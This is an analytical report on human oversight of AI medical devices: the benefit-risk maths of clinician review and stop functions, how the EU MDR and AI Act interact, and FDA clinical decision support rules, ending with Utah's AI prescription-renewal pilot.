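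The manufacturer needs to know how many false alarms matter as much as one detection. Decision curve analysis, a method from 2006, derives this number from the threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose to act. *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains that the odds at this threshold equal the loss from treating a healthy person divided by the gain from treating a sick one. Someone who would act at a 5% risk accepts 19 false alarms for each detection, so 31 fewer false alarms are worth about 1.6 detections. Someone who would act at a 2% risk accepts 49, so the same reduction is worth only about 0.6 detections.

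People would choose different thresholds, so analysts plot this "net benefit" over a range of them, as *Decision curve analysis* describes. A manufacturer could draw one curve with review and one without, and check whether review is better at every reasonable threshold.

### Delay and workload

Suppose that treatment would otherwise start at once, that review delays it by 30 minutes, and that each hour of delay seriously harms 2% of sick patients. For the 17 patients whose detections the clinician upholds, the delay causes 0.17 expected cases of serious harm. If a missed patient has a 40% chance of serious harm, the delay does about as much harm as missing 0.4 patients.

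| Effect of review, per 1,000 patients | Value in detections |
|---|---|
| One missed case caught | +1.0 |
| One correct detection overturned | −1.0 |
| 31 fewer false alarms, at 19 to one | +1.6 |
| Half an hour's delay | −0.4 |
| Total | +1.2 |

In this example, review is worthwhile only because it removes false alarms. At two minutes per patient, it also takes 33 hours of a clinician's time. Whether 1.2 detections justify those hours depends on how the clinician would otherwise use them.

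A two-minute check can delay care for much longer if cases have to queue for it. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and cases arriving at random, the average wait before the check starts is 2 minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, 18 minutes if she is busy 90% of the time, and 38 minutes if she is busy 95% of the time.

Such models can predict real waiting times fairly well. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) tested one against records from an American hospital, where software moved scans with suspected blood clots in the lungs to the front of the reading queue. The model predicted that reports on patients with clots would arrive 29.6 minutes sooner during working hours. The actual saving was 22.2 minutes (confidence interval 5.9 to 38.6). Outside working hours, when scans arrived less often, the model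 predicted a saving of 2.1 minutes. The actual saving was 2.8 minutes, which could be due to chance.

The study compared periods before and after the software arrived, so other changes may have contributed to the difference. It also concerned triage, not a compulsory check, but delay in both depends on how often cases arrive, how long each takes and how many people are available. A manufacturer that measures delay only on a quiet night shift would probably underestimate it.

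### When does stopping pay?

Take an invented controller that doses a drug automatically on a hospital ward. The model needs the expected number of serious injuries per day in three situations:

- Hn = 0.01 when the controller works normally;
- Hf = 0.10 when it has a fault;
- Hb = 0.02 on the fallback, when nurses adjust the drug by hand.

If the probability of a fault is p, the expected harm from continuing is (1 − p) × Hn + p × Hf, and the expected harm from stopping is Hb. Stopping therefore pays when:

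p > (Hb − Hn) / (Hf − Hn)

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.01/0.09, or about 11%. Stopping can be right even when most stops turn out to be unnecessary, because a fault does far more harm than a day of manual dosing.

| Injuries per day on the fallback (Hb) | Stop if the probability of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.012 | 2% |
| 0.02 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 44% |
| 0.08 | 78% |
| 0.10 or more | Never |

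A poor fallback sharply raises the threshold for stopping. If a nurse shortage on the ward at night raises Hb from 0.02 to 0.05, an alarm that justified a stop in the afternoon may no longer justify one.

The probability of a fault after an alarm depends on the alarm's accuracy. Suppose the controller has a fault on 1% of days, and the alarm sounds on 90% of those days and on 5% of normal days. The chance of a fault after an alarm is then 15%, which is enough to justify a stop with the good fallback. If the alarm sounded on 10% of normal days, the chance would be only 8%, and staff should keep the controller running.

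A similar formula, which doctors have not widely adopted, gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone with the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone without it. For the controller, B is the harm avoided by stopping it when it is faulty (0.08) and H is the harm caused by stopping it when it works (0.01), so the threshold is again 11%.

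Two of the limits they discuss also apply to stopping a device. First, the formula assumes that no further test is available. If a technician can check the controller in five minutes, checking first may be better than either stopping or continuing without a check. Second, the probability of a fault must be independent of the harm. A hospital that defined a fault as "a patient was injured" would count the injury twice, so it should define faults by the state of the device, such as a sensor that reads 20% too high.

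### What the models leave out

An average calculated from a small number of faults can miss rare catastrophes. If one in 100 of the controller's faults injured ten patients, Hf would double to about 0.20 and the threshold for stopping would fall to about 5%. But a manufacturer that had seen only 20 faults would have an 82% chance of having seen no catastrophic ones. For hazards like this, it may have to rely on engineering analysis and choose a lower threshold than the one calculated from its data.

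People and software can also make the same mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a workflow in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. The formula assumes that their errors are independent, and gives an accuracy of 93% if the people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. If the first person were instead wrong in every case the AI got wrong, and the second person were still right in 80% of disputed cases, accuracy would be 88%, lower than the AI alone. Shared errors also lower c in the review model, because a blurred image that misleads the software may mislead the clinician too.

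The effect of review can differ between patient groups. Suppose the software's sensitivity is 95% in one group and 70% in another, so the break-even ratios are 19 and 2.3. A reviewer with a ratio of 9 would lose detections in the first group and gain them in the second. Reviewing only the second group would therefore yield more detections than reviewing everyone or no one.

Helping one group can also make another wait longer. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) modelled the reading of brain scans and found that triage software shortened the wait for the conditions it targeted but could substantially delay the diagnosis of other urgent ones. A compulsory review that gives some cases priority could have the same effect.

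Neither formula includes accountability. A patient may want a named person to explain a diagnosis and answer for it, even if that person's review does not make the diagnosis more accurate. A hospital can reasonably keep a review for this reason, but it should know how many missed cases or how much delay the review causes.

### Entering the estimate in the risk file

The estimate belongs in the risk management file, where a manufacturer documents its ISO 14971 assessment. Van Vroonhoven explains that the manufacturer can split the probability of harm into P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2, the probability that this situation leads to harm.

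In the screening example, the software misses 2 patients per 1,000, so P1 is 0.2%. P2 is 40%, so the probability of serious harm is 0.08%. Review halves P1 by catching one of the two missed patients, but it also creates a new hazardous situation, in which a clinician overturns a correct detection, with a P1 of 0.1%. The total risk of a missed diagnosis is therefore unchanged. The standard requires manufacturers to check whether a safety measure introduces new risks, so the file should list both the reduced risk and the new one.

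If a safety measure is always part of a device's design, manufacturers commonly don't estimate the risk without it, and van Vroonhoven discourages them from doing so. Skipping the estimate avoids pointless work for something like an electrical cover. But it can hide a problem with built-in human review, because comparing the device with and without the review is the only way to find out whether the review helps.

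In June 2026, ISO published guidance on applying the standard to devices that use machine learning (ISO, 2026). The final draft calls human oversight "critical" for devices that act with little or no user involvement. It recommends that the risk team include people who know the clinical workflow and people trained in usability engineering, who are most likely to foresee mistaken overrides. The guidance excludes large language models and generative AI, so makers of medical chatbots have to adapt the general standard themselves.

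### How the FDA weighs such trade-offs

FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) lists the size, probability and duration of benefits and harms, including harm from false positives and false negatives. It also covers uncertainty, alternatives and patients' preferences. It has no formula for combining these factors.

A hypothetical example in the guidance resembles a review that dismisses a system's alarms. A blood test sorts 400 women whose mammograms would normally lead to a biopsy. It would spare 225 women a needless biopsy but delay the diagnosis of 3 of the 100 who have cancer, a ratio of 75 to one. The FDA points out that this ratio doesn't account for how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy. It might refuse approval without that information, though it would probably consult an advisory panel first.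 Under the exchange rate from decision curve analysis, the test does more good than harm only if a missed cancer is less than 75 times as bad as a needless biopsy.

The FDA once assessed an implanted heart monitor by subtracting its burden from its benefit. The monitor reduced time in hospital by about three days, but implanting it required two days in hospital. The FDA decided that saving one day did not justify the surgical risk, particularly as similar devices needed no implantation, and found the monitor not approvable. A manufacturer could assess a compulsory human review in the same way, by comparing the errors it prevents with the delay and new errors it causes.

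### Usability tests and trials

A usability test with simulated cases can give early estimates of c and w, but these are imprecise if the test is small. If clinicians review 18 correct detections and overturn none, the true rate of mistaken overrides could be as high as 15%. In the screening example, they would have to review 53 correct detections and overturn none to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the break-even value of 5.6%.

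Missed cases are harder to collect because the software in the example misses only 2 per 1,000 patients. So a test has to include far more errors than clinicians would see at work, which may keep them unusually alert and inflate c.

The test should also report results separately for correct and wrong outputs. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this in a non-medical experiment, using questions on which the AI had low confidence. Participants adopted 77% of the AI's correct suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones, so they were poor at telling the two apart. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. A manufacturer that counted every rejection of a wrong output as a caught error would greatly overestimate c.

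A trial of an oversight measure should randomly assign the measure itself. For example, everyone could use the same software, with a compulsory review for only half of them. A trial could also compare different forms of oversight. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice*, showing a person the AI's advice can work better than having the person and the AI judge separately, with a tie-breaker when they disagree, if the person is good enough at telling right advice from wrong. How good they need to be depends on the accuracy of both the people and the AI.

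These trials can be very large. A trial would need roughly 285,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing a rise from 18 to 19 detections per 1,000 patients. Comparing the output before and after review for the same patients could require less than a tenth as many patients. That design would not measure the effects of delay, so a manufacturer might combine it with a smaller trial that records waiting times.

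### Which data should manufacturers collect?

| Data | What it helps estimate |
|---|---|
| The software's original output and version, saved before anyone changes it | Sensitivity and specificity without review |
| Each override, what the clinician decided instead, and the patient's later diagnosis | c, w and the effect on false alarms |
| Later diagnoses for a random sample of outputs that clinicians accepted | Errors that both the software and the clinician missed |
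| Times when each case arrives, and when review starts and ends | Delay and workload |
| Each alarm and stop, its cause, and whether there was a fault | The probability of a fault after an alarm |
| Patient outcomes in normal operation, during faults and on the fallback | Hn, Hf and Hb |
| Patient group, site and equipment for every case | Unequal effects |

An override log without patient outcomes shows how often clinicians disagree with the software, but not how often they were right to. The outcomes are usually in hospital records, so the manufacturer needs an agreement with hospitals, and a lawful way to link them to the log, before the product goes into use.

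Ordinary hospital records may be too inaccurate or incomplete for such an estimate. Thompson and colleagues excluded 5,327 of 16,579 scans because the scan's end time, which staff had entered by hand, was later than the report. The image archive recorded when radiologists closed a case but not when they opened it, so the researchers had to estimate reading times from the gaps between closures. Software that automatically records when each scan ends and when radiologists open and close each case would avoid these problems.

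Hospitals can use planned maintenance to measure harm while the fallback is in use, without waiting for a fault. But they tend to schedule maintenance for quiet periods, when staff have more time to cope, so these measurements will probably underestimate the harm in an unexpected failure.

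## What happens when an oversight rule conflicts with the benefit-risk balance?

The MDR does not require a safety measure that leaves patients worse off on balance, so a manufacturer does not have to fit a stop function that does more harm than good. The AI Act probably leads to the same result, but its text is less clear. Before leaving out a stop function, the manufacturer should look for a safer way to stop the device, because there often is one.

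### How far the MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risk

Annex I to the MDR sets out the safety and performance requirements for all devices. Its first five sections govern how manufacturers deal with risk:

- Section 1 requires a device to perform as intended. Its risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, and compatible with a high level of protection.
- Section 2 explains that reducing risks as far as possible means doing so without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio.
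- Section 3 requires the manufacturer to manage risks throughout the device's life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
- Section 4 sets the order in which the manufacturer chooses safety measures.
- Section 5 covers use errors. The manufacturer must consider the device's ergonomics, the place of use, and the users' knowledge and training.

Section 2 matters most for human oversight. Suppose an insulin controller required its wearer to approve every automatic dose. The wearer could catch some doses based on false sensor readings, but would lose automatic control while asleep. If that loss caused more harm than the approval step prevented, section 2 would not require the step, and adding it could put the device in breach of section 1.

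The word "ratio" can mislead a manufacturer who reads it as simple division. Suppose a device prevents 50 deaths a year and causes 10. A compulsory check cuts the deaths it causes to 5, but the resulting delay cuts the deaths it prevents to 30. The ratio improves from 5 to 6, but the net number of lives saved falls from 40 to 25. The MDR defines the benefit-risk determination as an analysis of all relevant assessments of benefit and risk, which leaves room to count the 15 lost lives.

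Sections 3 and 5 matter because a stop function creates its own use errors. A nurse may press the button by accident, or mistake another machine's alarm for a fault in this one. The manufacturer could require a second press to confirm, but that would delay a stop that the patient needs.

### How the AI Act's risk rules differ

Article 9 of the AI Act follows nearly the same order of safety measures as the MDR but describes the limits of risk reduction differently.

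| | MDR, Annex I | AI Act, Article 9(5) |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Safe design and manufacture | Adequate design and development |
| Second choice | Protective measures, including alarms if necessary | Mitigation and control measures |
| Third choice | Information for safety and, where appropriate, training for users | Information under Article 13 and, where appropriate, training for deployers |
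| How far to reduce risk by design | As far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio | As far as technically feasible |
| Risk that remains | Acceptable when weighed against the benefits | Acceptable, with no mention of benefits |

The difference could matter for the invented wrist X-ray software. Withholding every result for a wrist in a cast is technically feasible and would avoid wrong results, but it would also lose the fractures that the software still finds. Section 2 of the MDR lets the manufacturer decide against withholding the results for that reason. Article 9(5) does not mention lost benefits, so the manufacturer would have to present the loss as a risk that doctors miss more fractures. That argument should work for most medical benefits.

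Article 9(4) helps a little more, because it requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements affect one another and to strike an appropriate balance in implementing them. A provider could argue from this that a stop function must not make the system less robust. But the balance is between the Act's own requirements, such as oversight and accuracy, so it is not a full benefit-risk test.

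Article 8(2) requires a product that contains a high-risk AI system to comply fully with both laws, but it lets the manufacturer combine their testing and documentation, which the MDCG strongly encourages. One risk file can therefore serve both laws.

### The MDCG's surgical example

According to the MDCG's June 2025 guidance (Question 18), the manufacturer should provide the oversight the laws require by building in operating limits that the system cannot override, keeping the system responsive to its human operator, and allowing people to intervene in critical decisions.

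In its answer to Question 19, the MDCG says that human oversight, such as a stop button, can count as part of ordinary risk management, and it applies the MDR's order of measures to such oversight. A manufacturer that knows its software misreads images from one scanner should therefore correct the software, if it can, before relying on radiologists to catch the errors. If oversight is a risk control, it is also natural to apply section 2 to it, although the MDCG does not do so explicitly.

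In robotic surgery, a healthcare professional supervises the device and can override it to varying degrees. For a highly autonomous surgical device, the MDCG advises that the software should not allow human intervention in critical parts of the operation if intervening would leave the patient at risk. The manufacturer must address this in its risk assessment.

That advice is awkwardly worded. It could mean that the software should lock the surgeon out during every critical part of an operation, or only that it should block interventions that would endanger the patient. The narrower meaning is more plausible, because a complete lock would contradict the answer to question 18 and leave a surgeon unable to act if she saw the robot about to cut the wrong vessel.

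In its answer on cybersecurity, the MDCG adds that a device needs an adequate benefit-risk balance in all possible operation modes. If being halted counts as one of those modes, the manufacturer must assess what happens to the patient after a stop as carefully as it assesses normal use.

The MDCG and the AI Board, which include representatives of all the member states, endorsed the guidance, so notified bodies will probably take it seriously. However, it is not legally binding and does not represent the Commission's official position. It also leaves "critical parts" undefined and cites no evidence from an actual device.

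### Comparing four ways to stop a surgical robot

A manufacturer can choose between several kinds of stop. Suppose a robot repairs arteries without a surgeon guiding each movement. It develops a fault in 10 of 1,000 operations, and a fault that continues injures the patient half the time. The supervising surgeon orders a stop in 40 operations, including 8 of the 10 with a fault. In both faulty and normal operations, half of her orders come while an artery is open. A stop at any other time injures nobody.

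| Design | What happens if the surgeon orders a stop while an artery is open | Injuries per 1,000 operations |
|---|---|---|
| No stop function | The robot continues | 5 |
| Immediate stop | The robot freezes, which injures 1 patient in 4 | 6 |
| Locked stop | The robot ignores the order | 3 |
| Controlled stop | The robot clamps the artery and then halts, which injures 1 patient in 20 | 2 |

The immediate stop causes more injuries than no stop, so section 2 of the MDR would not require it. But the manufacturer could not use that result to justify having no stop, because two other designs prevent injuries. The controlled stop prevents the most, so the duty to reduce risk as far as possible favors that design unless it reduces the robot's benefits in some other way.

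The result depends on the clamp working when the robot is faulty. If every fault also disabled the clamp and the robot carried on, the controlled stop would lead to about 4 injuries, one more than the locked stop. The manufacturer could reduce this danger by giving the clamp its own power supply and control circuit, and would then need to test the clamp with the main software disabled.

### Three ways to reconcile the two laws

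**Proportionality.** On this reading, the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) of the AI Act already resolves the conflict, because a stop that endangers the patient is neither. Article 8(1) supports this reading by requiring providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and their risk management when they apply the Act's requirements. The MDCG also supports it by linking the necessary level of oversight to the level of risk.

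A manufacturer might misuse the benefit-risk argument by calling any inconvenient control disproportionate. The argument justifies leaving out a stop only if the stop would harm patients. A maker of mammography software could not use it to justify omitting a control that returns the images to two human readers.

On a stricter reading, both laws apply in full, so every high-risk device needs a stop. Article 8(2) of the AI Act requires full compliance with both. Section 2 of the MDR's Annex I defines only that annex's duty to reduce risks, so it does not limit duties under other laws. Parliament also dropped its exception for harmful interruptions, which supports this reading.

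However, applying Article 14 in full also means applying its qualifier. If a stop were compulsory even when every possible version harmed patients on balance, the manufacturer would breach the MDR by fitting one and the AI Act by leaving it out, so the device would in effect be illegal. The AI Act bans certain AI practices in a separate article, and it would be odd for legislators to have banned a useful medical device through a list of things overseers should be able to do.

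On the third reading, good design removes the conflict because Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state. In the surgical example, the controlled stop complies with both laws and the immediate stop complies with neither. A safe state is simple to design for most diagnostic software. The screen shows that no analysis is available, and a clinician reads the images.

Some devices cannot be stopped safely at certain moments. A machine that pumps a patient's blood during heart surgery, for example, needs a backup pump or a way for staff to pump by hand. If nothing can take over in time, design alone cannot resolve the conflict, and the manufacturer has to rely on proportionality.

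The safe-state and proportionality readings therefore work best together. The manufacturer first looks for a stop that leaves the patient safe, following the rule that design comes before other measures. If no such stop is possible during part of a treatment, the manufacturer can limit the stop for that part and record why. The strict reading is the least convincing of the three, but a cautious manufacturer should still prepare for an authority that adopts it.

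True conflicts are probably rare for diagnostic and advisory software. Article 14 requires that people can stop the system, and this ability can cause harm only when someone uses it. If a hospital adds a compulsory check that delays treatment, the conflict comes from the hospital's policy, and the manufacturer cannot remove it by leaving out a stop button.

### How the machinery rules deal with harmful stops

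EU machinery law has an express exception that the AI Act lacks. Machines must normally have an emergency stop, but they are exempt if one would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures needed to deal with the danger. Where an emergency stop is required, it must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks.

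The exception covers only the emergency stop. A machine must still have a normal control that brings it safely to a complete halt. Under the machinery approach, the manufacturer of the invented robot could leave out the immediate stop but would still have to provide a safe way to end the operation.

The machinery exception is also narrower than the one Parliament proposed for the AI Act, which extended to cases where interference would harm performance. A manufacturer could not use the machinery exception merely because its product works better without interruption.

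The comparison supports both sides of the argument about Article 14. It shows that EU legislators regard some stops as useless or dangerous, but also that they know how to write an exception when they want one, so the lack of one in the AI Act is harder to dismiss as accidental. The machinery rules can also apply directly to some medical devices. Under the MDR, a device that is also a machine must meet the machinery rules where these are more specific than the MDR's own design requirements. This could include a surgical robot with moving arms, but not software that reads X-rays.

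### What the industry has claimed, and with what evidence

Manufacturers raised the conflict before the AI Act became law. In 2022, MedTech Europe warned in its *Key messages on the proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules* that oversight must not become "undue human interference". The association argued that excessive oversight or intervention could affect the benefit-risk ratio and cause some devices to malfunction. It did not name a device, describe a malfunction or give any figures.

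Manufacturers, healthcare professionals and patient groups made a similar claim in the *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare* (2023), dated 14 June, the day Parliament adopted its amendments. They wrote that the MDR and IVDR say excessive human interference could harm the benefit-risk ratio. Neither law says this explicitly. The claim is a reasonable inference from their general rules on risk, but how much interference is excessive depends on evidence about the particular device.

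The signatories also objected to an "absolute requirement" such as a stop button, and called for better training and authority for the people who oversee AI. The figures in the statement's annex concern the benefits of AI in general, and none measures harm from human oversight. For example, the annex cites a review in which most studies found that AI could cut radiation doses in children's imaging by 36% to 70%.

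The industry's complaint changed after Parliament approved the final text in March 2024. In *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (2024), MedTech Europe welcomed oversight requirements based on context instead of a single rule for every system. This supports the proportionality reading, since the association had feared an absolute stop requirement and did not find one in the final text. MedTech Europe still worried that manufacturers would interpret the link between the AI Act and the MDR in different ways.

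COCIR (2024), a trade association for makers of medical imaging and health IT, complained that the AI Act's risk-management requirements clashed with the MDR. The problems it listed include duplicate assessments, higher costs and overstretched notified bodies, but not excessive human interference.

By 2026, duplication had become the main argument. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026) supports regulating AI devices through the MDR and denies that this would be deregulation. It points to aviation, where the EU's safety agency includes AI requirements in its existing safety rules. The paper cites surveys on shortages and regulatory costs, but its chapter on AI does not quantify any harm from oversight or describe a device that a stop function made more dangerous.

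Clinical research provides better evidence for the industry's original concern. The near-block on drug orders delayed treatment for four patients, and physicians' edits worsened more of g-AMIE's diagnoses than they improved. These studies show that human control and forced interruptions can do harm, but neither tested a stop button on a medical device. A manufacturer that wants to rely on the argument will need data from its own product.

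### Why doctors and consumer groups want to keep the oversight duties

The German Medical Association (2026) argues that human oversight must always be ensured, because physicians are responsible for the whole process of diagnosis and treatment and cannot delegate that responsibility to AI.

The association writes "always" but does not say that a physician must be able to interrupt a system at every moment, a requirement that could conflict with the MDCG's surgical example. It describes the AI Act as requiring that people can "safely halt" a system, which is compatible with a stop that first clamps an artery.

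Its practical concern is hospitals, because the MDR has no concept of a deployer. If the AI Act no longer applied to medical devices, a manufacturer might still provide a stop function, but EU law would no longer require the hospital to give someone the training and authority to use it.

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) and five other organisations, including consumer and hospital groups, make the same point in CPME's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026). They add that the AI Act already avoids much of the duplication manufacturers complain about by allowing one set of technical documentation, one declaration of conformity and reporting of health-related incidents through the existing device system. This answers the objection to paperwork better than the objection to conflicting rules, because two requirements can still be incompatible when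 they are documented in a single file.

Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden, agrees with parts of both positions. He told Medical Device Network that the oversight requirements in Article 14 are "completely needed", but he would welcome a single framework under the MDR if it included them. He worries about a disorderly transition in which nobody knows when, or whether, the requirements will move into the MDR. He also thinks the practical difference is limited, because responsible companies were already doing most of what the AI Act requires.

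### The proposal to move AI rules into the MDR

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed COM(2025) 1023, a revision of the MDR and IVDR. It would move both laws from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Most of the AI Act's duties, including those in Article 14 on oversight and Article 26 on deployers, would then no longer apply to medical devices.

In their place, the Commission could add AI requirements to Annex I of the MDR through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council. It would have to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The German Medical Association wants the text to require the Commission to include them, and to name human oversight and deployers' obligations expressly, because the proposed wording would allow weaker rules.

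The move could make conflicts with the benefit-risk balance easier to resolve, depending on how the Commission writes the new rules. If they treat oversight as a way to reduce risk, section 2 of Annex I would apply and the manufacturer could reject a harmful stop function. If they copy Article 14 as a separate design requirement, section 2 might not apply, and the conflict would remain, but within a single annex. Requiring a stop function "unless it would worsen the benefit-risk ratio" would resolve the conflict.

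There could also be a gap between the old rules and the new ones. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* notes that the MDR has no human oversight requirement of its own. Its general rules could still require a stop function as a risk control, but they would not require all the abilities in Article 14. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warns that nothing guarantees when the delegated acts would arrive or what they would cover.

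MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, also wants the new rules to be due within 12 months of the revision entering into force. The German Medical Association wants the AI Act to keep applying until the replacement rules take effect. This would protect patients better because it works even if the Commission misses a deadline. But if the revision entered into force by August 2027 and the Commission took 12 months, the new requirements could be ready by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties for devices are due to begin. Manufacturers would then have little or no time to adapt.

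### Where the proposal stood in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus kept medical devices in Section A, but the revision of the MDR reopened the question of whether they belong there. According to CPME's letter, a draft opinion from Parliament's internal market committee rejected the Commission's plan.

The health committee took a different view. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee adopted its position on the revision on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The committee supports removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the MDR, and asks the Commission to propose AI rules for medical devices through delegated acts. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, which could fill part of the gap that the doctors' organisations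 identified.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned on the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members assess devices, so they have a commercial interest in independent testing. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in less of it.

The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which it could begin negotiations with the Council. Until both adopt a new law, Article 14 is still due to apply to medical devices in August 2028. A manufacturer designing a device now can prepare for either outcome by providing a stop that leads to a safe state and recording the evidence for any phase in which the stop does not work. That evidence would be useful under the MDR whichever law contains the oversight rules.

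## How do United States rules treat human review and autonomous devices?

In the United States, human review helps determine whether clinical software is a medical device. Software that gives clinicians advice they can check for themselves may fall outside device law. Software that analyses images, advises patients directly or supports urgent decisions is generally regulated as a device, and the FDA judges each product on its own evidence.

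### Which decision-support software is exempt

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four criteria. The software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
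2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support a healthcare professional, or give her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

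Whether software is a device depends as much on the kind of data it analyses as on the kind of advice it gives. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. The FDA accepts that medical information and patterns lie on a continuum. The table applies the FDA's examples to products like those in earlier sections.

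| Software | Exempt? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights abnormalities on a mammogram | No | It analyses an image |
| Uses hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings to warn staff that a patient is deteriorating | No | It analyses a pattern and supports urgent decisions |
| Calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a person with diabetes | No | The user is a patient, and the decision is urgent |
| Warns a doctor that two drugs interact | Yes, if she can review the basis | It matches the patient's record to accepted sources |

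To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how they built and tested it, and how it performed in clinical studies. The FDA also recommends that the software alert the clinician when a patient's data are missing or unexpected.

Two of the FDA's examples describe software that ranks approved treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. The software for cancer drugs is exempt from device regulation because it gives the doctor the full study reports and shows which studies best match the patient. The software for depression does neither, so it is a device. A developer can therefore change a product's legal status by disclosing more, without making its recommendations more accurate.

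### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. It did not ask for public comments before replacing the guidance. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, an article on an FDA law blog, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size.

The most important change concerns software that recommends only one option. The 2022 guidance treated such software as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. An example is a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

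The old approach pushed developers to offer a list even when only one treatment made sense, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The new approach does not explain how a developer should judge that a single option is appropriate. It may also make review less thorough, because a doctor who sees one drug can accept it without making the comparison that a list requires. The FDA has not changed its reading of the law, so it could withdraw this leniency later, as Gonzalez and Newberger point out.

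The FDA also will not enforce device rules for software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a device. The guidance gives no cut-off, so the status of a score that predicts events a month ahead is unclear.

The FDA's treatment of time-critical software barely changed. The agency used to exclude this software because of the kind of recommendation it gives, and now excludes it mainly because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation.

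The revision mentions AI only in passing, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a step for AI. Covington notes that it does not address chatbots for clinicians or AI-generated prescription renewals. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the revision but question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

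### Can clinicians really review the basis?

The FDA says automation bias increases in urgent situations because users cannot adequately consider other information, and it cites a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference as support. The rule it draws from this is still sensible, since a doctor with two minutes to treat a stroke cannot read a set of study reports.

Clinicians may not rely on their own judgement even when they have time and information. In the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had time, reference sources and AI training. Disclosure lets a doctor check a recommendation, but she may not check it, or may miss an error when she does.

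The exemption is easiest to defend for simple software, such as a drug-interaction warning that a doctor can quickly check against the drug's official label. It is hardest to defend when software draws on thousands of patient records to recommend one treatment, because checking the recommendation properly could take as long as choosing a treatment without the software. A missed error also matters more with exempt software, because the developer does not have to show the FDA how accurate the product is before selling it.

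In its guidance, the FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design allows independent review. Such a test should include wrong recommendations as well as correct ones.

A separate federal rule requires disclosure about predictive tools in health-record software, but the government has proposed withdrawing it. Without the rule, developers seeking the FDA exemption would still have an incentive to disclose how their software works. Developers whose tools would count as devices even if they disclosed this, such as sepsis alerts, would not have that incentive.

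### LumineticsCore: a result without a specialist

In 2018, the FDA authorised LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, to screen people with diabetes for retinal damage. The software produces a result from photographs of the eye without a specialist reviewing them. Specialist review would not have exempted the software from device regulation, because it analyses medical images. Since no reviewer corrects its errors, the software should be judged on its own sensitivity and specificity in the kind of clinic that will use it.

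The clinic also needs a plan for unreadable photographs. If software reported a blurred image as healthy, a patient could go home with untreated disease. Withholding the result and sending the patient to an eye clinic is safer, but each referral uses an appointment that screening was supposed to save. A study that counts only readable images would therefore overstate how much the device can reduce specialists' work.

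An accurate positive result helps only if the patient then gets treatment. If half of the patients with a positive result never see an eye specialist, software with 90% sensitivity leads to care for only 45% of those with disease. A clinic could gain more by booking the appointment before the patient leaves than by also having a person read every image.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing autonomy by starting with physician review and then relaxing it. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 eligible drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

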